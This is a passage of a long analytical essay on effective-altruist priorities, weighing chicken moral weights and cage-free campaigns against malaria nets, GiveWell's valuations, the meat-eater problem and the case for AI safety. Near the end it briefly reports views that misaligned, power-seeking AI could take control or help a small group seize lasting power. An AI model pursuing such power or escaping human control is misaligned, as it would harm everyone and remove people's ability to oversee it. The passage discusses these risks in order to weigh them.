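Gaps in the data don't explain all of these differences. A biologist could learn everything about a chicken's nervous system and still not know whether to count its neurons or its abilities, because that depends on what makes a feeling intense. Rethink Priorities chose its traits by asking which ones matter on some version of hedonism or some theory of pleasure and pain, and it has no independent way to check the results. Its rule of assuming no difference between species unless there is evidence for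 one is less neutral than it sounds, because someone who started from the opposite assumption could read the same studies and reach a much lower figure.

Rethink Priorities argues that its numbers are a useful baseline even for people who reject its assumptions. That is reasonable if those people can adjust the numbers with a single multiplier, such as a hierarchicalist's fixed discount. It is less reasonable if the discount grows with the severity of the pain, as in Lloyd's formula, because a chicken would then need different numbers for different severities of pain.

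Averaging over the theories doesn't produce a neutral answer either, because somebody has to decide how much weight each theory gets. The average is also very sensitive to the highest figure. Suppose a donor is 90% confident in neuron counts and gives the other 10% to Rethink Priorities' median. Her average for a chicken is about 0.036 in units of human welfare, fourteen times the neuron-count figure. If she had used units of chicken welfare instead, the average would be close to the neuron-count figure. This is an instance of the two envelopes problem.

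## Comparing help for hens with saving human lives

Estimates of a chicken's moral weight range from zero to about a third of a human's. Whether that range matters to a donor depends on the relative costs of helping a hen and helping a person. In 2016, helping a hen looked so much cheaper that most weights in that range would have led to the same choice.

### The 2016 calculation

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, compared two ways to spend a dollar. He then ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The foundation estimated that campaigns to make food companies give up caged eggs spared more than 200 hens per dollar. Karnofsky imagined that each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, so a dollar bought

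$$200 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 100$$

hen-life-years, at one cent each. A year of human life, saved with malaria nets, cost about $100.

If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If it matters W times as much, they do 10,000 × W times as much good. W is the same moral weight as before, provided that a healthy year takes a hen as far up her own range as it takes a person up theirs. The campaigns and the nets do equal good per dollar when W is 0.0001, meaning that one person counts as much as 10,000 hens, the figure in Reese's footnote.

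Karnofsky thought W was unlikely to fall in the "precise, narrow range" where the two uses of money would be about equally good. Someone who values a person as much as 10 to 100 hens should think the campaigns are 100 to 1,000 times better, and someone who values a person astronomically more should buy nets. The results would be within a factor of three of each other only if W were between about 0.00003 and 0.0003.

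The hen figure may count time twice. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns would spare about 250 hens a year of confinement per dollar, assuming they brought companies' pledges forward by five years. In another estimate, it got 120 hens and called the five years a fairly arbitrary assumption. Both figures are already in hen-years, the number of hens multiplied by the years each one gains. If Karnofsky's 200 came from the same source, it should not have been multiplied by two years per hen, and the ratio should have been 5,000W. A factor of two would have changed hardly anyone's choice in 2016.

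### The same sum at current prices

Both kinds of help now look more expensive. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 for the nets GiveWell funded in 2022–2024. MacAskill's older figures, $3,500 per life and $100 per healthy year, imply about 35 healthy years per life saved, so a healthy year would now cost about $157. GiveWell also estimates that the $1 billion or more it has directed to malaria prevention will save over 235,000 lives, which is roughly $4,300 per life, or $120 per healthy year.

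The estimates for hens have changed much more. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League*, a 2025 review of one of the main groups running these campaigns, estimates that the group's work to hold companies to their cage-free pledges helps about 11 hens per dollar. Its *Animal Welfare Observatory* estimates about eight for another group's cage-free work. Using Karnofsky's two years and 25%, 11 hens come to 5.5 hen-life-years per dollar, down from 100 in 2016. A dollar spent on nets buys 1/157 of a human year, so the campaigns now do 5.5W × 157, or about 860W, times as much good as nets.

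A pessimist could use a lower estimate. Saulius Šimčikas estimated for Rethink Priorities that past campaigns for laying hens and meat chickens had affected 9 to 120 chicken-years per dollar, and more than one even on very pessimistic assumptions. The table assumes the 25% improvement throughout. Its last two columns show how many times as much good the campaigns do as nets, first using Rethink Priorities' median for a chicken and then using a weight based on neuron counts.

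| Source of the hen figure | Hen-life-years per dollar | Cost of a healthy human year | Break-even W | Campaigns vs nets, W = 0.33 | Campaigns vs nets, W = 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | 100 | $100 | 0.0001 | 3,300 | 26 |
| Open Philanthropy, lower estimate | 30 | $100 | 0.0003 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators, 11 hens | 5.5 | $157 | 0.0012 | 290 | 2.2 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators, 8 hens | 4 | $157 | 0.0016 | 210 | 1.6 |
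| Rethink Priorities, pessimistic | 0.25 | $157 | 0.025 | 13 | 0.1 |

At Rethink Priorities' median, the campaigns do better than the nets in every row of the table. For someone who weights animals by neuron count, the campaigns were much better in 2016 but are now about as good as the nets, so the answer depends on details such as how long a hen benefits. Karnofsky's narrow range has moved close to this view, which some people hold.

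All of the hen figures are uncertain. Animal Charity Evaluators calls its own highly uncertain and gave them only moderate weight, mainly because it is hard to know what companies would have done without the campaigns. The Humane League's own estimate is only about two hens per dollar, but the charity counts the hens that a company's policy covers and doesn't multiply by the years the change lasts. If those companies would otherwise have kept their cages for another ten years, two hens would amount to 20 hen-years, close to the 22 hen-years for 11 hens at two years each. The 25% is even less certain. Karnofsky only asked readers to imagine it, and halving it halves every ratio in the table.

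### Simnegar's thousandfold gap

In 2023 Ariel Simnegar used Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges and an analysis of cage-free campaigns to argue that the campaigns do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Simnegar then showed how much a reader could concede and still reach the same conclusion.

Suppose that pleasure and pain make up only 1% of human welfare, and that hens have none of the other goods. The human welfare range is then 100 times wider, so a hen's weight falls to a hundredth of what it was, but the campaigns are still ten times better. The result is the same if hedonism is true but a unit of human welfare counts 100 times as much as a unit of hen welfare simply because it is human.

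Anyone who makes both concessions will conclude that nets are ten times better than helping hens. Simnegar recognised that milder versions could also add up. If pleasure and pain are 1% of human welfare and humans get a tenfold bonus, the thousandfold gap disappears. Simnegar also allowed that the next dollar might do only a tenth as much as the average dollar. The gap would then start at 100, and either of the large concessions would close it alone.

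Simnegar thought even one concession of that size was hard to defend. Simnegar also argued against the more extreme view that pleasure and pain make up only 0.1% of human welfare, which would close the whole gap by itself. On that view, a world where hundreds of people drowned in lava would be good overall if one other person had enough love and knowledge. Simnegar also cited patients with chronic pain who would accept a 20% chance of dying for an 80% chance of a cure.

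The patients' willingness to gamble is less conclusive than it seems. Chronic pain deprives people of friends, work and hobbies, so someone who cares mostly about those things might take the same gamble. A critic of Simnegar's position asked instead whether people would enter a machine that gave them perfect pleasure for life but cut them off from everything real. Many refuse, so they evidently value something besides pleasure, but their refusal doesn't show that pleasure and pain make up as little as 1% of what they value.

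### Oehlsen's reply for Open Philanthropy

Emily Oehlsen, who led the foundation's grantmaking on global health and wellbeing, replied that the foundation's own estimates put the gap within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), not three. She thought one order of magnitude was within the margin of error.

Part of the difference was the price of the next grant. Oehlsen said that Karnofsky's 200 hens came from a quick calculation about the first successful campaigns in the United States, and that by 2023 the foundation had already covered many of the strongest opportunities. She put the next grant at about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in Šimčikas's analysis. That alone cuts 1,000 to 200. (A fifth of his range is about 2 to 24 chicken-years per dollar. The 22 hen-years in the current calculation fall within it, so that calculation may already reflect the harder conditions.)

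Something else must account for a further factor of at least 20. Open Philanthropy used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities did, based partly on earlier work by its own researcher Luke Muehlhauser, but Oehlsen didn't publish those weights. At current prices, a tenfold advantage for hens corresponds to a W of about 0.012, or roughly 86 hens to a person.

The remaining dispute was over how bad the worst experiences are. Oehlsen asked whether they are further below neutral than the best ones are above it. She calculated that Simnegar's thousandfold claim implied that moving a chicken to better conditions for 0.85 years does as much good as a year of human life.

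That exchange rate is surprising even for someone who accepts Rethink Priorities' median. If a healthy hen-year is worth a third of a human one, each year in better conditions must be worth about 3.5 healthy hen-years. On a symmetrical range with good health at the top, moving a hen from the worst possible life to the best would gain her only two healthy hen-years. So the claim is true only if caged hens suffer pains much further from neutral than good health is. Some people who have had kidney stones would find it easy to believe that pain can be that bad. But Karnofsky had assumed a gain of 0.25, 14 times smaller, and two people could agree on W and still differ by that much.

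Oehlsen said that she was highly uncertain about all of these quantities and didn't want readers to trust precise figures too much. Her caution is understandable, but it means outsiders can't tell how much of the disagreement is about hens and how much is about campaigns.

### When a small chance seems to settle it

Many people first respond to these numbers by saying that hens don't matter nearly that much. Advocates often answer with what critics call the multiplier argument. Someone who is 99% sure that hens count for nothing, and puts the other 1% on Rethink Priorities' median, has a W of about 0.0033. By that weight, the campaigns still do almost three times as much good as nets at current prices. Karnofsky described the general form of the argument, in which even a 1% chance that an outlook is right seems reason enough to follow it if it makes a kind of giving look 10,000 times better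 than the alternatives.

During the 2024 debate week, a donor to global health explained what can go wrong with this reasoning. Imagine two charities, A and B. Each does either 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, with even odds, and the result for one tells you nothing about the other. There are four equally likely cases:

| A | B | B ÷ A | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
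| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | −999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **250.5** | **0** |

The two charities are equally good, so a donor has no reason to switch from A to B, even though B does 250.5 times as much good as A on average. The table would look the same with the names reversed, so A also does 250.5 times as much good as B on average. A donor who wants to do the most good should look at the average difference, which is zero. The average ratio is misleading because a case where A does badly counts as a thousandfold win for B, while the mirror-image case counts against B by less than one point.

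The donor then invented numbers for the choice between people and animals. Hedonism is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, a dollar does 1 unit of good in global health and 500 in animal welfare. If it is false, the dollar does 1,000 units in global health and 1 in animal welfare. The expected values are:

$$\text{global health} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 500.5$$

$$\text{animal welfare} = 0.5 \times 500 + 0.5 \times 1 = 250.5$$

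Global health is twice as good as animal welfare. Yet the average ratio of animal welfare's value to global health's is about 250, so someone who used the multiplier argument would give everything to animals.

The donor let the value of global health vary so much because they weren't confident that the people whose lives they helped to save would feel more pleasure than pain, but were confident that those people wanted to live. If hedonism is true, fulfilling that wish has no value in itself, so the donor loses much of their reason for buying nets.

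The result depends on the 1,000. Suppose saving a life does K times as much good if hedonism is false as if it is true. Take the current estimate that helping hens does 290 times as much good as nets under hedonism, and suppose it does no good otherwise. If hedonism is as likely to be true as false, nets win only if K is more than about 290. Rethink Priorities' largest suggested cut for rejecting hedonism corresponds to a K of 3, and the view that pleasure and pain are 1% of human welfare corresponds to a K of 100. But if helping hens does only ten times as much good as nets under hedonism, a K of 10 is enough. So the example shows that a fair chance that hens matter a great deal may not settle the choice. But for someone who accepts Rethink Priorities' median, nets win only if the non-hedonic side of human life has an extremely high value.

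The multiplier argument is sound when the value of helping people is the same whichever theory is true. If a donor doubts only whether hens feel anything, as with Yudkowsky's theory of the self, a child's life is worth just as much to her either way. She can then multiply the value of relieving the hens' suffering by the small chance that they suffer, and compare the result with the value of saving a child.

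### Whether to measure in humans or in hens

These difficulties are a version of the two envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other holds either half or double your amount, so it seems to hold 1.25 times as much on average, and you should switch. By the same argument, you should then switch back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains the mistake with envelopes that hold $10 and $20. If you have the $10, you gain $10 by switching, and if you have the $20, you lose $10. The "1.25 times" comes from treating "your amount" as a fixed unit when it is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

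A comparison of species can use either a human's welfare or a hen's as its unit. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, quotes a 2018 passage in which Karnofsky tried both. Suppose a chicken has a 50% chance of counting for 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance of counting for nothing. If a human is the unit, the chicken is worth 0.5% on average, so it is better to help 300,000 chickens than 1,000 people. If a chicken is the unit, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. Even if that number is only a million, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens on average, so it is much better to help the 1,000 people. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to measure in humans, but had no clear principle for the choice.

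The choice of unit also matters for people less confident in neuron counts than the donor who was 90% confident in them, though it needn't change their decision. One forum user gave neuron counts a weight of one-twelfth and Rethink Priorities' median the rest. A person is then worth about 3.3 chickens with humans as the unit and about 35 with chickens as the unit. At current prices, the campaigns are about 260 times as cost-effective as nets in the first case and 25 times in the second.

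Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised effective altruists on such questions for years, thought the issue was serious enough that Rethink Priorities' estimates did not persuade him. Commenting under Emily Oehlsen's reply, he compared an elephant with a fruit fly. Reward and punishment may adjust millions of times as many computations in the elephant's brain as in the fly's, and he thought it reasonable to give some credence to the idea that moral importance grows with that number. If that idea gets 1% credence, the ratio is a million, and the other 99% goes to the two animals counting equally, then the elephant is worth about 10,000 flies when the fly is the unit. When the elephant is the unit, the fly is worth 0.99 of an elephant, and complete confidence in equality would raise that only to 1.

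Shulman argued that Rethink Priorities had in effect fixed the human's value in advance, which guaranteed its conclusion that small animals matter a great deal. He said the same method could make simple thermostat-like programs outweigh insects, and then individual electrons outweigh the programs. He still favoured spending more at the margin on animal welfare than on the foundation's other global health and wellbeing grants, because so few funders support animal welfare.

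Fischer replied that his team had considered the two envelopes problem at length and still thought the approach worth developing. He treated the choice of alternative estimates as a separate question. More neurons might allow more intense feelings, but they might also make an animal clever enough to manage without intense ones. Perhaps intensity stops increasing above some low threshold. Given these possibilities, Fischer thought an elephant and a fly might differ by a few orders of magnitude but probably not five or six. He wanted a method whose result wouldn't depend mainly on whichever unlikely theory posits the largest gap between species.

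Shulman answered that he didn't regard the theory as unlikely. He also worried about the opposite mistake, and gave the example of a future AI mind that controls billions of bodies as a single whole. If welfare doesn't grow with the size of a mind, its suffering would count for as little as a billionth of what it would if the same computations were split among separate minds.

The forum user with the one-in-twelve weight suggested averaging the ratios with a geometric mean, which gives the same answer in either unit. A person would then be worth about 4.5 chickens. Shulman objected that this hides real differences in scale. Comparing the mass of humanity with the mass of one person on twelve measures, eleven of them per-head averages, would give a geometric mean that put the two masses within a factor of ten.

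### The case for human units

St. Jules was himself sceptical of such comparisons until late 2023. He argues for measuring in humans because people learn how bad pain is by being in pain, not from a theory, and a migraine wouldn't hurt any less if neuroscientists announced that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion. So someone who is unsure whether pain depends on neurons is unsure how much of that same badness there is in a hen. He compares this with finding out that ice is water, which doesn't change how valuable water is but means there is more of it in the world than we thought.

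Nobody knows a hen's experience as directly as people know their own, so it makes little sense to use a hen's value as the fixed unit of comparison. A hen may also have no moral weight, in which case expressing a person's value as a multiple of a hen's would require dividing by zero.

Shiller, who works at Rethink Priorities, defends the published estimates in much the same way. The project assumed hedonism throughout, so its models differed on the evidence for intense feelings and almost never on what is valuable. Each model keeps the human range at 1 because people already know how good and bad their own experiences can be.

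Several commenters found the result odd. One imagined a human and an alien who meet in space just as an accident sets a companion of each adrift. They can rescue only one companion, and the human is slightly closer. The human thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as people, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many, and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. If welfare depends on neurons, an alien is worth

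$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 3.025$$

humans, so the human tries to save the alien. The alien reasons the same way and tries to save the human. The commenter thought that both should simply save whoever was closer, and that a method that fails with aliens probably fails with chickens too.

Shiller granted that it was a bit weird for each side to favour the other but denied that they were making a mistake. Each knows what its own life feels like and not the other's, so they have different evidence and can reasonably reach different answers. This reply seems better suited to hens than to aliens. Neither side in the spaceship case knows which of them has more neurons, so when each favours the other, the symmetry suggests that the result comes from the choice of unit. The comparison between people and hens isn't symmetrical, because biologists have evidence about both,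 and nearly all of it suggests that the person has at least as much at stake.

St. Jules accepts that measuring value in human units doesn't fully solve the problem. A person may think it equally likely that a bad pain matters twice as much as an unfulfilled wish to live, or half as much. If they set the value of either one at 1, the other is worth 1.25 on average, so the problem arises even within a single human life. He suggests measuring everything against each human reference point separately, then using another method to decide between the results, such as an imaginary parliament in which each outlook gets votes. This is the same uncertainty as in the global health donor's example. Shiller's defence doesn't remove it either, because it assumes that only pleasure and pain count.

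St. Jules still expects the results to favor chickens. If each reason to help a person is at least half as likely to apply to a chicken, with at least a hundredth of the strength, a chicken's weight is at least 0.005. At current prices, that weight would make the campaigns about four times as good as nets.

### Advocacy against advocacy

All of these comparisons are between hen campaigns and malaria nets, and GiveWell calls the evidence for nets exceptionally strong. Hen campaigns are a form of advocacy, so estimates of their effects depend on guesses about what companies would have done without them. The same global health donor objected that anyone who accepts this kind of evidence for hens should also accept it for people, and compare the campaigns with the best advocacy for human health.

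The donor estimated that a dollar given to Giving What We Can, which persuades people to give, raises about ten dollars for effective charities. They had also seen claims that campaigns against lead exposure are 5 to 20 times as cost-effective as nets, though they hadn't examined those claims closely. If donations to help humans did ten times as much good, the ratio would fall from 860W to 86W and the break-even weight would rise to about 0.012.

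The fundraising half of this objection is weaker than it looks. If a dollar spent on persuasion can move ten dollars to nets, perhaps another could move ten dollars to hen campaigns, and the multiplier would cancel out of the comparison. This reply doesn't apply to the campaigns against lead, which, like cage-free campaigns, press companies or governments to change what they do, but directly benefit people.

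The donor also pointed out that hens can't tell campaigners whether a reform helped them, so animal advocates are more likely to do harm without noticing. The donor didn't think this was a serious worry for cage-free campaigns, for which the evidence is fairly good. Animal Charity Evaluators found strong evidence that hens suffer much less outside cages, and that companies had fulfilled the vast majority of pledges due by 2024. But more than 40% of all pledges were due in 2025, and most of those companies weren't reporting any progress.

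If the claims about lead are right, hen campaigns do between 43W and 173W times as much good per dollar as campaigns against lead. At Rethink Priorities' median for W, that is 14 to 57 times as much good. If W is based on neuron counts, lead campaigns do two to nine times as much good as hen campaigns, whereas nets and hen campaigns were nearly tied.

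## The moral premises of global health and AI safety

A donor who buys bed nets also takes a position on several moral questions, which the comparisons between hens and nets treated as settled. She assumes that a child in Nigeria matters as much as a child on her own street, that saving the child does more good than making some poor families richer, and that she can ignore the harm to the chickens the child will eat.

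### Children in other countries

In 1972 Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone thinks they must wade in and save the child, even though it would muddy their clothes. Singer explained this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies at any distance, so he concluded that we have the same duty to help a starving child in Bengal.

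Most people don't live this way. In the comments on Grilo (2024), *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, one user observed that common-sense morality lets us do nothing while thousands of children die every day of preventable diseases. Another commenter gave the partialist version of this view, on which people may put their own children first, or give to research on the rare cancer that killed their father, and strangers abroad have no right to their money. The pond may also be a poor model of charity. Plant (2022) notes in *The Meat Eater Problem* that the intuition weakens if there are hundreds of people to save and each rescue requires some sacrifice.

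Impartiality is philosophically controversial, but a donor needs little of it to choose bed nets. By MacAskill's figure, a healthy year from Britain's National Health Service costs about 255 times as much as one from nets does now. A British donor who thinks a compatriot counts for a hundred times as much as a Nigerian still does more good with nets. Only a donor who values compatriots more than 255 times as much, or who thinks foreigners have no claim on her at all, should keep the money at home.

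### What a child's life is worth in income

Charities for the poor produce different kinds of benefits, so GiveWell assigns a value to each outcome. It calls these values moral weights, but they compare different benefits to humans and are unrelated to W. GiveWell (2025) values doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. It values preventing the death of a newborn at 84, a five-year-old at 134, a forty-year-old at 86, and someone over 80 at 12. Sparing someone a year of complete ill health is worth 2.3.

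The choice of weights can change which charity ranks highest. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of 15 people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two deaths from malaria. The table shows the value of these options with today's weights (30 for a case of clubfoot, 127 for a child aged one to four) and then with the 48 units that GiveWell gave a child's life in early 2019.

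| What $10,000 buys | Value today | Value if a child's life is worth 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled consumption for 15 people | 15 | 15 |
| Clubfoot corrected in 8 children | 240 | 240 |
| 2 malaria deaths prevented | 254 | 96 |

Preventing malaria deaths does much better than giving cash under either weight, although the cash figure leaves out benefits to the recipients' neighbours. But malaria prevention and clubfoot treatment score nearly the same today, and clubfoot treatment would score much higher if a child's life were given a weight of 48.

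The 48 came from weights that GiveWell's staff each proposed. Some of them considered how personhood develops with age, which is close to Kagan's reason for ranking animals below people. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people in poverty for their preferences. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, it surveyed 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. The respondents valued saving lives more highly than the staff did, and preferred saving young children over older people. GiveWell raised the value of a life to 100 at any age, and later adjusted it by age after surveying about 70 of its largest donors.

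In IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, a substantial share of respondents always chose to save another life, however many people would get cash instead. IDinsight at first suspected that hypothetical questions were distorting the answers, but careful pilots in Kenya and India in 2025 produced the same result, and many people explained their choice as a matter of principle. They reject the premise that lives and income belong on one scale, much as Regan would have rejected a figure for W. GiveWell overrides their view by using a finite number.

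GiveWell calls its approach ad hoc and says it remains "unsatisfied". In its podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, it says it has no special advantage in answering philosophical questions. GiveWell (2025) also announced an experiment of up to $10 million for programmes that raise incomes, which it will judge as if a life were worth about 50 doublings of income instead of 100. That is a small amount compared with the $397 million it directed in 2024. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposed replacing the method entirely and measuring both income and deaths averted in years of life adjusted for well-being.

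So global health does depend on contestable moral numbers. But those numbers have changed by a factor of two or three, while the moral weights that reasonable people give a chicken differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### The chickens a saved child will eat

GiveWell's moral weights don't cover nonhuman animals. *PSA for vegan donors* reports that a donor complained after a podcast mentioned giving livestock to poor families, and learned that GiveWell therefore wouldn't rule out such programmes.

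GiveWell's omission of animals goes back to its founders. In an early post for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that his co-founder Elie Hassenfeld valued animals' lives far less than he did. Even so, Karnofsky couldn't bring himself to give money to animal charities when it could go to global health. GiveWell says it leaves animal charities out because it specialises and other organisations evaluate them. A commenter on *Should GiveWell offer Animal Welfare regrants on an opt-in basis?* suspected that GiveWell also wanted to avoid the uproar that publishing any moral weight for animals would cause.

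Specialisation explains why GiveWell doesn't recommend hen campaigns, but not why it ignores the effects of its own grants on hens. Someone who survives malaria will probably eat meat for decades, and much of it may come from animals with miserable lives. Effective altruists call this the meat-eater problem.

Plant's version uses American figures, in which feeding roughly 300 million people for a year took about 1,440 million chicken-years of life, or about five per person. If the average chicken is as unhappy as the average person is happy, each meat eater causes five times as much unhappiness as the happiness in their own life, and saving a stranger from the pond makes things worse overall. Plant says that anyone who avoids meat because of the suffering it causes can't dismiss this possibility, though he doesn't say that it is true, and so can't be sure that we must save the drowning child.

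He argues that no single objection easily removes the problem. To tip the balance, friendship, knowledge and other goods would together have to be worth four times as much as happiness in an ordinary life. A discount for lower moral status would have to be at least 80%. But several smaller concessions can be enough together. If the chicken is only half as unhappy as the person is happy, the other goods double the value of the person's life, and the chicken's status halves its claim, then the five becomes about 0.6 and saving the stranger is good again.

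Net recipients also don't eat like Americans. Grilo, who writes often on the EA Forum, estimated the ratio of animal suffering to human happiness country by country, counting poultry, farmed fish and farmed shrimp. He used Rethink Priorities' median for a chicken, 0.332, and scored a year in a conventional broiler shed at −2.27, where a perfectly happy chicken-year is +1. That makes each bird's year as bad as losing

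$$2.27 \times 0.332 \approx 0.754$$

healthy human years. His figure for shrimp is −7.13, mainly because he thinks most of them die slowly in air.

These scores conflict with Rethink Priorities' assumption that pleasure and pain are symmetrical, under which no year can score below −1. The last column of the table applies that limit and puts every farmed animal at the bottom of its range.

| Country | Poultry per person | Suffering ÷ happiness, Grilo | The same, with no year below −1 |
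|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.5 | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| China | 4.3 | 34.6 | 8.5 |
| India | 0.6 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Nigeria | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

So saving a life in Nigeria does more good than harm even if every farmed animal there has the worst possible life, unless extreme pain is much worse than perfect happiness is good. Oehlsen raised the same question about Simnegar's estimate. In China, the harm exceeds the benefit either way.

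Grilo acknowledges large caveats. People who receive GiveWell's help are poorer than others in their countries and eat fewer animals, though he thinks they are also less happy. Lower child mortality tends to go with smaller families, so saving a child may not increase the population in the long run. Chickens' lives may also improve.

Karthik, a GiveWell employee giving a personal view in the comments, mentioned practical doubts like these but said they weren't his reason. He would reject any weight for animals that made saving children harmful, though he couldn't offer a tight philosophical defence. Another commenter called this motivated reasoning, but it is respectable to reject a premise because it conflicts with a firm conviction. The species-overlap argument relies on the same method, since it assumes that we may not treat disabled people as we treat animals. Karthik's conviction also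 rules out less than he may have thought. In Nigeria, it is compatible with Rethink Priorities' median estimate for chickens, as long as the range is symmetrical.

Others objected that the argument condemns a child for meals she hasn't eaten. Plant's argument depends only on predicting consequences, not on blame. A rescuer might similarly hesitate to save a drowning dictator because of the harm he would go on to do, though most people will still feel that saving a child isn't much like saving a dictator.

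The most useful reply for donors came from Ben Millwood, who argued that any harm a gift to global health does to animals is much smaller than the good the same money could have done at an animal charity. Grilo's figures support this. He estimates that a dollar given to cage-free campaigns prevents harm equivalent to losing 4.59 years of healthy human life, so offsetting a year of an average Nigerian's diet costs about 46 cents. Offsetting sixty years costs $28, or half a percent of the $5,500 it takes to save a life. A donor worried about the meat-eater problem can therefore fund bed nets and give another $28 to cage-free campaigns for each life saved.

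Then Grilo (2025), in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, counted ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes, and his conclusion reversed. Saving people expands farmland, which he thought reduced the number of soil animals, and he guessed that their lives are bad. He now thinks GiveWell should go on counting only humans. He also puts the chance that soil animals have bad lives at close to 50%, so the whole calculation is almost as likely to come out negative as positive. A donor could reasonably decide not to be guided by effects this speculative. That would be a much better defence of GiveWell's practice than specialisation.

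### AI safety for people alive now

The simplest case for AI safety needs no unusual moral premise. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone saves 8,000 lives on average. Saving that many with malaria nets costs about $44 million, so AI safety does better than nets if $44 million spent on it reduces that chance by more than one in a million.

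Nobody can measure whether AI safety work meets this standard, but that uncertainty is empirical, and someone who cares only about living humans can accept the reasoning. If hens count at Rethink Priorities' median estimate, the standard is much harder to meet, because the campaigns do about 290 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. AI safety work would then have to achieve the same cut in risk for about $150,000.

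The case for AI safety, like the case for global health, leaves out animals. If farmed animals suffer 15.5 times as much as people are happy, or even 3.9 times, human extinction would remove more misery than happiness in the short run. Hardly anyone wants to draw that conclusion. But those who argue that GiveWell should count the welfare of chickens ought to say whether AI safety researchers must count it too.

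Counting only people alive now also limits how much delay to AI one can justify. Slowing AI down might make it safer, but AI powerful enough to threaten everyone could probably also speed up medicine enormously. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay benefits people alive now only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by around three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI would do less for medicine, a smaller reduction is enough.

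### People who may never be born

Longtermists think much smaller reductions in risk justify a delay, because they also count the people who would live later. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million of them on average, as well as the 8,000 people alive today.

Two views of population ethics treat those million lives differently. On total utilitarianism, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, so adding a happy life improves the world just as making an existing life happier does. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Human extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people who died, but the people who would have been born later would never exist, so their absence would be worse for nobody.

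Both views have awkward consequences. Total utilitarianism implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining why a wasteful energy policy that worsens climate change seems plainly wrong. The policy changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer from it in 2200 wouldn't have existed otherwise, and it isn't worse for any of them.

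The same difficulty affects hens, though animal advocates seldom mention it. A pledge to go cage-free in three years helps hens that haven't hatched. A cage-free barn would probably hold different birds than a caged one would have, so the pledge may make no particular hen better off. The usual reply is that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one isn't good. Plant lists the badness of creating unhappy lives among the premises of the case against meat. Like longtermists, advocates for hens therefore need a view about individuals who don't yet exist, though the advocates' view is easier to accept.

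Global health and longtermism can also conflict. GiveWell expects contraception to improve women's income, health and autonomy, but a total utilitarian would have to count the children who won't be born as a loss.

Someone unsure whether future people count fully might reason that even a 1% chance is enough, because 1% of a million future lives is 10,000, more than the 8,000 present ones. This has the same form as the argument that even a 1% chance of Rethink Priorities' median being correct favours hens over bed nets. A longtermist who relies on this calculation for future people but distrusts it for hens should have a reason for the difference.

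The longtermist case also depends on the future being good and on safety lasting. If people spread factory farming or worse to other planets, survival might add more suffering than happiness. In the comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), Millwood pointed out that preventing extinction matters enormously only if the risk is high now and will later become permanently low, because otherwise we have merely postponed extinction.

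### From extinction to who runs the future

Hutchinson's post describes how longtermists' concern has shifted from extinction towards dangers such as a small group using AI to seize lasting power. She finds some good reasons for this shift. AI systems understand human intentions better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes a takeover by an AI with alien goals less likely. Progress has been fast but continuous, so ambitious people have had enough time to plan how to control the technology while governments lag behind. American institutions also seem less able to restrain such people.

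She also distrusts some of the causes. People with no interest in the distant future worry about concentrated power too, so longtermists have an incentive to emphasise it. She still thinks it is extremely hard to affect anything predictably over thousands of years, except by preventing extinction.

MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction. He thinks humanity would probably survive a loss of control to AI (perhaps 80% likely or more), because keeping some people alive would take a minute share of the solar system's resources. Another commenter thought extinction was the more likely result. MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars, but a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He also reported a survey of 16 people at a summit on existential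 security that February. As a group, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI that seeks power second, biological risks fifth, and the well-being and rights of AI systems seventh. The sample was small and self-selected, so it can't represent longtermists generally, but the ranking fits Hutchinson's impression.

The shift changes which moral premises the argument depends on. Anyone who cares about living people has a reason to keep them from dying or being ruled by a dictator. But a longtermist who wants to influence who governs the next million years must also say what makes one future better than another.

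### Whether AI systems count

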